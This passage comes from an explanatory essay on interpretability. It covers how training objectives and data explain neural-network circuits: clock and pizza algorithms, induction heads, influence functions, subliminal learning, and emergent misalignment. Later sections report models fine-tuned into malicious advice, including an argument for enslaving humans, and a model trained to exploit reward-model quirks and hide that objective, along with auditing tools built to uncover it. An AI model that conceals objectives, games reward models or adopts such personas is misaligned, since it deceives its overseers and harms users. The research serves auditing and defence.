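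One result fits less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. The peer-reviewed version of *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) reports strong evidence for the predicted effects across five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

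These predictions were specific and many were surprising, so the study is good support for explaining behaviour by training, but much weaker support for explaining circuits that way. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model contains anything that calculates the two terms in Bayes' rule. Many different circuits could make a model favour likely text, and the argument gives no reason to expect one over another.

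### Do reasoning models make the same mistakes?

Reasoning models have a second objective. After learning to predict text, they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to get better at solving problems in written steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

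The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the tasks were harder, for instance when all the words to sort began with the letter i. A trace of it also remained in the model's hidden reasoning, which was far longer for making words from second letters (99.9% accuracy) than from first letters (100%).

McCoy and colleagues take these results to support their approach. They argue that o1 reasoned better because it was trained to reason, and kept the old weakness because it was presumably also trained on next-word prediction. However, they had said at the outset that the weakness might either shrink or persist. When two objectives have opposing effects, the explanation gives a definite prediction only if we know how strongly each one shaped the model, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training.

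The evidence is less direct for later models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model but can write out its steps. GPT-4o wrote out the correct method for decoding a cipher but then answered "ranker", an English word, instead of the correct but meaningless "rakibo". *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether models could restore scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions. They got 30.2% of the common expressions exactly right but only 9.9% of the rare ones. This also fits the prediction, but a model may fail to restore a rare expression because it never learned that expression.

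Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how much researchers still disagree. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models mostly retrieve and combine patterns from their training text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes a well-known set of critical results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. An OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, so the best current models can probably decode a shifted sentence whether or not it makes sense. If they make no mistakes, their accuracy can't reveal whether the old habit remains, but the amount they write before answering still could, as it did with o1.

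### Clocks and pizzas

The training objective doesn't fix the mechanism, because networks trained on the same task can work in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed this for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They used the name "clock" for the method Nanda had found, and discovered that some networks use a different one, which they named the "pizza".

A pizza network starts with the same points on a circle but averages them instead of adding their angles. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at about 140° and 50 is at about 70°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 105°. Doubling that gives 210°, the angle of 37, which is the right answer. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and such lines cut the circle into slices.

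The pizza works better for some pairs of inputs than for others with the same sum. The numbers 73 and 77 also add up to 150, but at frequency 14 they are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.014 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. The distance is 0.82 for 100 and 50. A pizza network therefore gets almost no signal from frequency 14 for 73 + 77 and has to rely on its other frequencies, while a clock network handles both sums equally well. Researchers can therefore tell the two kinds of network apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the difference between the two inputs.

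Ordinary transformers tended to learn the clock method. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that both numbers had equal weight, the network learned the pizza method. Small changes to the settings or the random starting weights could also change the method, and some networks ran several methods side by side.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the 2025 study of how many frequencies different networks use, argues that clocks and pizzas are variants of one algorithm at a more abstract level. On its account, each group of neurons with a shared frequency, in both clocks and pizzas, narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together leave only one. In the earlier example, frequency 14 could barely separate 37 from 45, but frequency 35 could do so easily.

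Both descriptions can be correct. Whether the objective fixes the mechanism depends on how much detail the word "mechanism" covers. The objective seems to lead a range of architectures to narrow down the answer with several frequencies, but it doesn't determine how they combine the two points. This difference could matter in practice, because predicting which sums a network would do worse on if a frequency stopped working requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

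### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with identical behaviour but very different internal structure. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns its colour, and both produce the same picture of a skull. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers could also draw a picture for each internal neuron to see how the network builds up the skull.

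One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A program varied the networks behind the chosen pictures by changing their weights and sometimes adding neurons. This process led to a network that produced a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Researchers trained the other network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull.

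They describe the inside of the trained network as fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts handle what could be a single idea, as if a programmer had copied the same code into several files. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. For example, a set of neurons in an image generator might alter both someone's hair colour and the leaves in the background. The evolved network was much closer to well-organised software, in which one part handles each idea and the other parts can reuse it.

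This is strong evidence that behaviour doesn't determine mechanism, at least in a small network. It is weaker evidence that the objective doesn't determine mechanism, because one network had to match a target picture while the other had to please a series of visitors. The search methods also differed. Kumar and colleagues suspect that aiming at a single fixed target contributes to the disorder, and they expect similar disorder from other methods that do so. If they are right, the objective may explain the disorder quite well, because an objective that measures only the finished picture doesn't reward organising the parts that produce it.

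### Same training, different rules

A cleaner test is to change only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. Some of the resulting differences are minor. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that followed circuits through training and across model sizes, and found that the overall mechanisms stayed fairly constant while the neurons involved kept changing. In another study, the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's meanings were in different layers depending on the seed.

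Other differences affect what a model does. Suppose a network has to judge whether brackets match, and every training example either is properly nested, like (()), or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network could learn to check the nesting or just to compare the two counts. Both rules classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about )(, where the counts are equal and the nesting is wrong.

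Li and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained hundreds of small transformers on one artificial classification task. The models agreed on the training data but applied several different rules to new kinds of input. All the models had the same objective, so it couldn't help predict which rule a particular model would follow, but their attention patterns did. If a model's attention followed the nested structure of familiar examples, the model usually applied a nested rule to unfamiliar ones. This held even when ablation suggested that the rule didn't depend on those attention patterns, so the patterns helped predict the rule but weren't necessarily the mechanism behind it.

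In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity can affect what a system appears to aim for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level.

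This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The reward was correct, since it depended on the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward favoured neither. We can explain a circuit that steers the character to the right by saying that it earned reward, but the same explanation would be true of a circuit that steers it towards the coin, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

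An explanation might do better if it cited the architecture and the optimiser as well as the training objective. A network can probably learn to keep going right more easily than it can learn to recognise a coin. That would be a reason to expect the wrong goal, but it comes from how networks learn, and we couldn't have inferred it from the reward alone.

### Why frequency 14?

The training objective can't explain why the adding network uses one particular frequency rather than another. If every number is multiplied by 2, wrapping round at 113 as before, all the correct sums stay correct. For example, 100 + 50 = 37 becomes 87 + 100 = 74. The network receives its numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the relabelled task is just as hard for it as the original. But a wave with frequency 14 under one set of labels has frequency 28 under the other.

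Anything about the objective, the architecture or the optimiser that favours 14 must therefore favour 28 just as much. Multiplying by other numbers extends this to all 56 frequencies. Nanda's network uses 14 rather than 15 because of its random starting weights, the particular 30% of pairs it trained on, and how training proceeded from them.

The objective, together with a penalty on large weights, can thus explain why training produced some circuit of this kind rather than a lookup table, but not why it produced this circuit rather than another of the same kind. The difference between 14 and 15 matters little, since either would work. But the objective also doesn't explain why a network learns one of the two bracket rules rather than the other, or one of the two goals in the video game, and those differences determine what the system does when conditions change. To tell whether the unexplained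 part matters, we have to find out what else training could have produced.

### A mechanics of learning

Some researchers expect theory to close part of this gap. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that the architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. They think the obstacle is complexity, as it once was in physics, and propose calling the coming theory "learning mechanics".

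Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and extreme cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that are easier to analyse than real ones. They also cite simple laws, such as those relating a model's error to its size, and a growing understanding of settings such as the learning rate. Finally, very different networks often develop similar internal representations, which suggests there is something general to explain. They hope the theory will give AI safety work a firmer foundation.

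But they want a theory that accurately predicts averages and other broad statistics, not everything inside a network, and they say it should give up detail for insight. Physicists can similarly calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. For modular addition, such a theory might explain why transformers settle on between three and eight frequencies, or predict how often a given setup will learn the pizza algorithm, but it wouldn't predict that a particular run will end with frequency 14.

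Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. This division of labour seems sensible. With a good theory, researchers could estimate how likely a circuit was to form instead of just saying it was to be expected, which no one can yet do for most circuits.

Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who compare models across seeds implicitly treat the differences between seeds as noise to average out. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to understand training in general, but an assessor has to vouch for one particular network. If 90% of training runs produced the rule the developers wanted, she would still have to examine that network to find out whether it was one of the other 10%.

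## Explaining a circuit by the training data

The network that ran past the coin had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, which explains its mistake better than the reward does. Data attribution is a systematic way to look for such explanations. It estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour or for an internal part of a network.

### What Anna contributed

Suppose Anna was one of the 1,000 names microgpt trained on, and we want to know what difference it made. We could delete Anna from the list, shuffle the remaining names, train again, and repeat this many times. The average change would measure Anna's effect on networks trained on this kind of list. Or we could keep the original run's starting weights and order of names, and ask how Anna affected that one network.

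The answers can differ because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, later training examples have more influence on the finished model. If the network saw Anna at step 3 of 1,000, it had 997 more steps in which to lose what it learned from the name, compared with two if it saw Anna at step 998. Averaging over shuffled training orders removes this difference. Someone choosing data for the next model will probably want that average, but an assessor needs to know about the run that produced the network she is assessing. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two questions.

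### Influence functions

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of its millions of examples, so researchers use influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate how the model would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training.

Take a model with a single weight, θ, which guesses the same length for every name. It trains on Jo, Anna and Elizabeth, which have 2, 4 and 9 letters, and its error on each name is half the squared difference between θ and the true length. The best value of θ is the average, 5. The influence of an example *z* on any quantity *f* that depends on the weights is

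influence = −∇*f* · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) is the slope of the error on that example, and ∇*f* is the slope of the quantity we care about. H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the slope of the average training error changes as the weights move. If H is large, the weights are at the bottom of a steep valley, and one example can't shift them far.

We care about θ itself, so ∇*f* is 1, and H is also 1. The slope of the error on Elizabeth is 5 − 9 = −4, so her influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. To estimate the effect of removing her name, one of three, we divide by 3 and reverse the sign, which predicts that θ will fall by 1.33, to 3.67. Retraining on Jo and Anna gives 3. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change and we removed a third of the data. With 300 names, it would be off by only about 0.3%.

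The formula has more serious problems when applied to networks. H has an entry for every pair of weights, about 200 trillion for a network with 14 million weights, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is doubtful for a network halfway through training. And it ignores the order of the examples, so an Anna at step 3 gets the same score as an Anna at step 998. Influence scores are therefore best treated as predictions to be checked by retraining.

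### How an induction head copies

The best-studied circuit for this purpose does the copying task that Makou and colleagues used. If a text mentions Luther Kinnard and later repeats "Luther", an attention head called an induction head helps the model predict "Kinnard".

An induction head normally needs help from a second head, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Kinnard" now includes the information that it follows "Luther". When the model reaches the second "Luther", the induction head, in a later layer, attends mostly to "Kinnard" because it followed the first "Luther". The induction head then copies that token, raising its score as the next word. The same two heads work for names the model has never seen.

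In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues examined model checkpoints to see when induction heads form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes their findings. Early in training, the models relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from having seen a sequence before. The heads then formed quite abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same period the models got much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

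The timing suggests that the heads produced the new ability, but the two could have appeared together without one causing the other. The review adds that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model now depends on the head, not that the heads originally produced the ability.

### Removing a tenth of the data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to individual pieces of training text. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and trained its four smallest models (14 million to 160 million weights) from scratch. They kept the official data order and random seeds, so an altered run differed from the original only in the examples they had changed. Their experiments therefore come close to addressing how a particular run depended on its data.

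For the smallest model they proceeded as follows.

1. They picked the strongest induction head and found when it formed. Their measure was how much attention the head pays to the correct earlier token when a random sequence appears twice. This score starts at around 0.1 and climbs to between 0.4 and 0.5, and in this model the climb took place between steps 1,000 and 2,000.
2. For *f* they used the amount by which the head raises the score of the correct next token in made-up repetitive sequences.
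3. They calculated the influence on *f* of all 1,024,000 samples of text from those steps, counting only the head's own weights.
4. They took the 100,000 most influential samples, just under 10%, and ran the training again. In one run the network learned nothing from these samples, and in another it received extra copies of them at step 900.

In all four models, removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples made almost no difference. To test whether repeated phrases alone explained the effect, the researchers also added samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other properties. These had less effect than the samples with high influence scores. Chen and colleagues got similar results for previous-token heads.

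Many of the most influential samples are unlikely choices for teaching a model English. One is an XML file of colour settings that repeats almost identical blocks of meaningless characters. Others include computer code, LaTeX mathematics, and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. These samples make sense as causes of a copying circuit, because copying reduces the model's error most on repetitive text.

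To test whether the repetition itself was responsible, the researchers had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. They added 10,000 to 100,000 of these artificial samples to each model's training data. The table gives the head's score at the end of the period they studied.

| Pythia model | Ordinary training | With artificial samples | Increase |
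|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These effects are moderate but consistent. The largest model's own patterns raised its score by only 2.6%, and patterns from the smallest model helped it more. This suggests that the useful property is fairly general across networks.

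Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning by comparing the error on the 500th token of a text with the average error on the first 50. In-context learning got worse when they removed the influential samples and better when they duplicated them, and the induction heads changed in the same direction. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. It is better evidence than the timing alone, since they caused the change themselves. But they changed the data rather than the heads directly, and repetitive text might improve the heads and in-context learning separately, by teaching other parts of the network to use context too. They concede that a hidden common cause remains possible. Ruling it out would require stopping the heads from forming without changing the data.

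### Why the head formed when it did

Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the head does not exist because of the XML files and similar samples, although they describe these influential samples as necessary for it. The models with samples removed eventually reached about the same scores as the models with extra copies. The head's score also rose noticeably when the researchers prevented the smallest model from learning from a randomly chosen 95% of the samples in the period.

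The influential samples were spread evenly through the training data rather than concentrated just before the head appeared. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later, the replacements worked too. The head seems to form once the network has seen enough repetition of any kind, and very repetitive samples get it there faster. The influential samples can therefore explain why the head formed when it did, but not why the network formed one at all.

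The influential samples are a good explanation of why the model had this head by a certain step. To explain why it has the head at all, we have to cite the repetition found throughout its training text, an objective that rewards predicting that repetition, and an architecture in which heads can work together. Olsson and colleagues showed that the architecture matters by building the previous-token step into the attention calculation, which let the circuit form in a single layer.

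The attributed samples don't explain why one head learned to copy rather than another. Chen and colleagues found that the samples they had selected for one induction head also strengthened the other induction heads, and had roughly ten times as much influence on induction heads as on most other heads. In the model with 160 million weights, changing the data weakened some induction heads while strengthening others. The data explain why the model copies, but which head copies probably depends on the starting weights, as the choice of frequency 14 did in the adding network.

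All the retraining was on very small models. For two larger ones, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores but didn't test them because that would have taken too much compute. The highest-scoring samples for these models repeated a structure more than exact words, as in a list of television episodes or a table of monthly figures. This is plausible for a more capable model, but it remains an untested prediction.

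### Wolves in a list of numbers

The connection between repetitive text and a copying head is easy to see, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the training data has no visible connection to what the model learns. They called it subliminal learning. The experiment begins with a teacher model instructed to love some animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated it with freely available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

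The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then use 10,000 of the rest to fine-tune a second model, the student. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) The student never receives the instruction about the animal, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks the teacher's, as when one student chose cats.

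Nief and colleagues measured how often the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves. The rate was 8.9% before fine-tuning. The rate after fine-tuning depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. It rose as high as 50.4% when both fine-tuning and the test used the usual prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", but was 12.9% when the researchers left that prompt out of the test. With a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT" at both stages, it reached 97.9%.

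The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A number called the rank sets how complex the add-on can be. With the Qwen prompt at both stages, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the model's weights were trained instead.

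That is why they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. The title may overstate the case, because Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Still, the later study makes subliminal learning look like a much less dependable way to pass on traits.

Nief and colleagues also found where in the network much of the effect arises. When they switched on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, they recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. They knew exactly which data had caused the change and roughly where it was, but anyone who read the data would have found only numbers.

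Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced the effect to a minority of the numbers, where the teacher and the student would make different predictions. When they kept the student from learning from these numbers, it didn't pick up the preference. A reviewer with both models could find the numbers that mattered in the same way, but she still couldn't see any connection to wolves in them.

### Which bad examples matter?

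Someone reading the training data that causes emergent misalignment could see that the data are bad but would probably not guess how far the effects spread. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2025, after fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then produced malicious advice about matters unrelated to code, and one produced an argument for enslaving humans. This didn't happen with models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

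In a follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect. They fine-tuned versions of four models on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or security, using sound answers for some versions and subtly harmful ones for others. They then asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time. The highest rate among the models trained on sound answers was 0.42%, or one reply in 240.

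Influence scores can help identify which of the harmful examples cause the misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that share. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different starting points and orderings. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that, after retraining, examples in the same category differed in how much misalignment they caused.

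All 5,900 examples were bad advice, so sorting them by content would have put them in one group. Paulo and colleagues ranked them by how harmful they were, using a program that detects harmful content, and found that removing the examples it rated worst made no significant difference.

Paulo and colleagues then asked a language model to rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but filtering by these ratings worked less well than filtering by influence. They say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

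It may not be possible to explain a training example's influence from the example alone. For career and educational advice, influence rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas rankings from different runs of one model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the model matters as well as the data. A model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers to different questions were afterwards.

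### Villains in the earlier data

One explanation for this is that the model had partly learned the misbehaviour before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that pushes a model towards misaligned answers when researchers activate it artificially. In the model's original training data, quotations from morally dubious characters activate this feature most strongly. If fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an existing persona, the advice explains why the persona became dominant, but the model learned the persona from text much earlier in training.

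To look for that earlier text, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated features of this sort. The top pages were often about villains, domination or abuse. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they had to use a substitute collection because the models' training data are secret.

They then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. Models trained on lightly edited human-written text gave at most 4.6% misaligned replies, and the model with that rate gave 32% incoherent replies. When another language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, training on those raised the misaligned rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Training the same model on questions and answers based on random pages gave a rate of 4.0%. So the subject matter contributed, but it wasn't enough to produce the higher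 rate without either the question-and-answer form or something about machine-written prose.

A result from Zhang and colleagues supports this form of explanation. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum and found that this data also caused broad misalignment. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but even the most popular ones had some. A reviewer would probably not flag those popular answers as a cause of misalignment.

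### The same answers under a different instruction

Betley and colleagues' teaching example showed that a harmless reason for a request can change what a model learns from the same kind of code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They train the model with a system prompt that asks for the trait they don't want, then test it without the prompt.

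In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training examples had no added prompt, the model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. When they began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish in the test, although it still often wrote in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model trained without the prompt replied in Spanish about 60% of the time, while a model trained with the prompt on its Spanish examples never did.

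Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to correct. The error formula makes this plausible. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the error on that word, −ln *p*, falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Training pushes up the word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model can produce the right answer by following the prompt, so training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general.

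They tested the idea by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these facts worked after the model learned them but not before. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar pattern in a toy experiment. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that prompt.

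The technique also reduces emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A prompt describing code with subtle errors also worked, but not a placebo that used much of the same wording and didn't mention errors.

The "evil assistant" prompt helped even when the training answers weren't harmful. Tan and colleagues had found that training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, could make them misaligned, and the prompt reduced this effect. But a model inoculated against misalignment can still give broadly misaligned answers if the system prompt in a test is "You write insecure code".

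The two lift engineers wrote identical timeouts for different reasons, whereas here identical answers lead to different models when they are paired with different prompts. A list of influential examples that omits the prompts could therefore mislead a reviewer about what the model learned from those examples.

### Reading the top hundred examples

A reviewer given an induction head and the hundred training samples that influenced it most would see a lot of repetition, and could reasonably guess that the head has something to do with copying. She could then test that guess, for instance by checking whether the model wrongly copies an old serial number into a new order. Chen and colleagues also tried their method on features, and traced one that responds to LaTeX back to pages of LaTeX. When the attributed text has such an obvious property in common, reading it is an easy way to form or check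 a hypothesis about a circuit.

She might also learn of risks nobody would have looked for. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) started with a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples and removed the 20% whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to a standard attack on their safeguards. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems, and ordinary coding tasks. A reviewer could describe what these examples had in common, but nothing in their text would explain why they were unsafe.

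Reddy and colleagues also compared insecure code with closely matched secure code. In a misaligned version of Mistral, the insecure example in a random pair had an effect more like that of the model's harmful answers 87% of the time. For Qwen, the figure was only 60%, and chance is 50%. This connection is in the gradients, so finding it requires the model as well as the text.

She couldn't conclude from even a flawless ranking that the induction head would have formed without those hundred samples. For that, she would need the run in which the network learned nothing from 95% of the samples. She also couldn't infer from the XML file of colour settings that anyone wanted a copying circuit. The people who assembled Pythia's training data could tell her why they included computer files, but presumably none of them did so to produce an induction head.

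## Whether a finished model reveals what it was trained for

Suppose the reviewer has only the finished network, not its training data, and tries to work out what its developers trained it to do. With an ordinary model, nobody could check her answer, because nobody has a full list of what the training taught it. Researchers therefore give a model a purpose, keep that purpose secret, and ask somebody else to find it.

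### The invented Oxford study

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have quirks that a language model can exploit to get a higher score.

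*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team planted this objective. The model first trained on text that included fake documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did so.

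Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, looked for suspicious features, and tried to get the model to reveal the objective. One method was to make it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may not conceal it when writing as somebody else.

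Because the winning teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Later work suggests the data mattered a great deal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* used people, who can't play the same auditing game twice, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to finding the objective.

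Even the interpretability tools may have worked partly as a search engine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents could win with a feature-finding tool trained on text that included the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them.

### Turning activations into words

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, gives better evidence that some of this information is in the network itself. It uses two extra copies of the model being studied. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits something important should score badly.

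Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

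The tool's training text didn't include the fake documents. The tool started as a copy of a model that had trained on them, but an investigator can always make such a copy. The choice of layer mattered more. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an investigator would have learned about the chocolate bias but not the reason for it.

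These descriptions also contain many mistakes. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool produced a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which more training didn't reduce. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was planning.

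Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on models with various kinds of hidden knowledge.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Best earlier interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model gives hints about | 21% | 4% |
| A coded instruction the model follows but doesn't mention | 59% | 52% |

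The oracles also had to recover facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, from models that had learned these facts in fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles themselves and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%.

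*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes reducing these errors by improving the training conversations and feeding in activations from several layers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the text behind an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. This recovered the gist of the text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. That should reduce hallucinations, but knowing what a model has just read is not enough to know what its developers trained it for.

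### Cat coffee

Planted purposes may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and added a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

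One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's answer included a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given these results identified the preference for cats without asking the model any questions.

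Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 models, including some that had learned false facts about baking and some trained on bad medical advice. An agent given the activation results and allowed five questions identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models. The best agent without those results identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces are so clear because every fine-tuning example has the same subject. If that subject is baking, a model can lower its error by shifting its predictions towards baking on every input. To check this, the researchers replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. This raised the error on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and lowered the error on ordinary text in two.

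If this is the cause, more varied data should hide the traces, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the purpose. Training a model to hold ordinary conversations left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for commercial ones. The 91% is also weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model with many purposes.

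### Fifty-six models with something to hide

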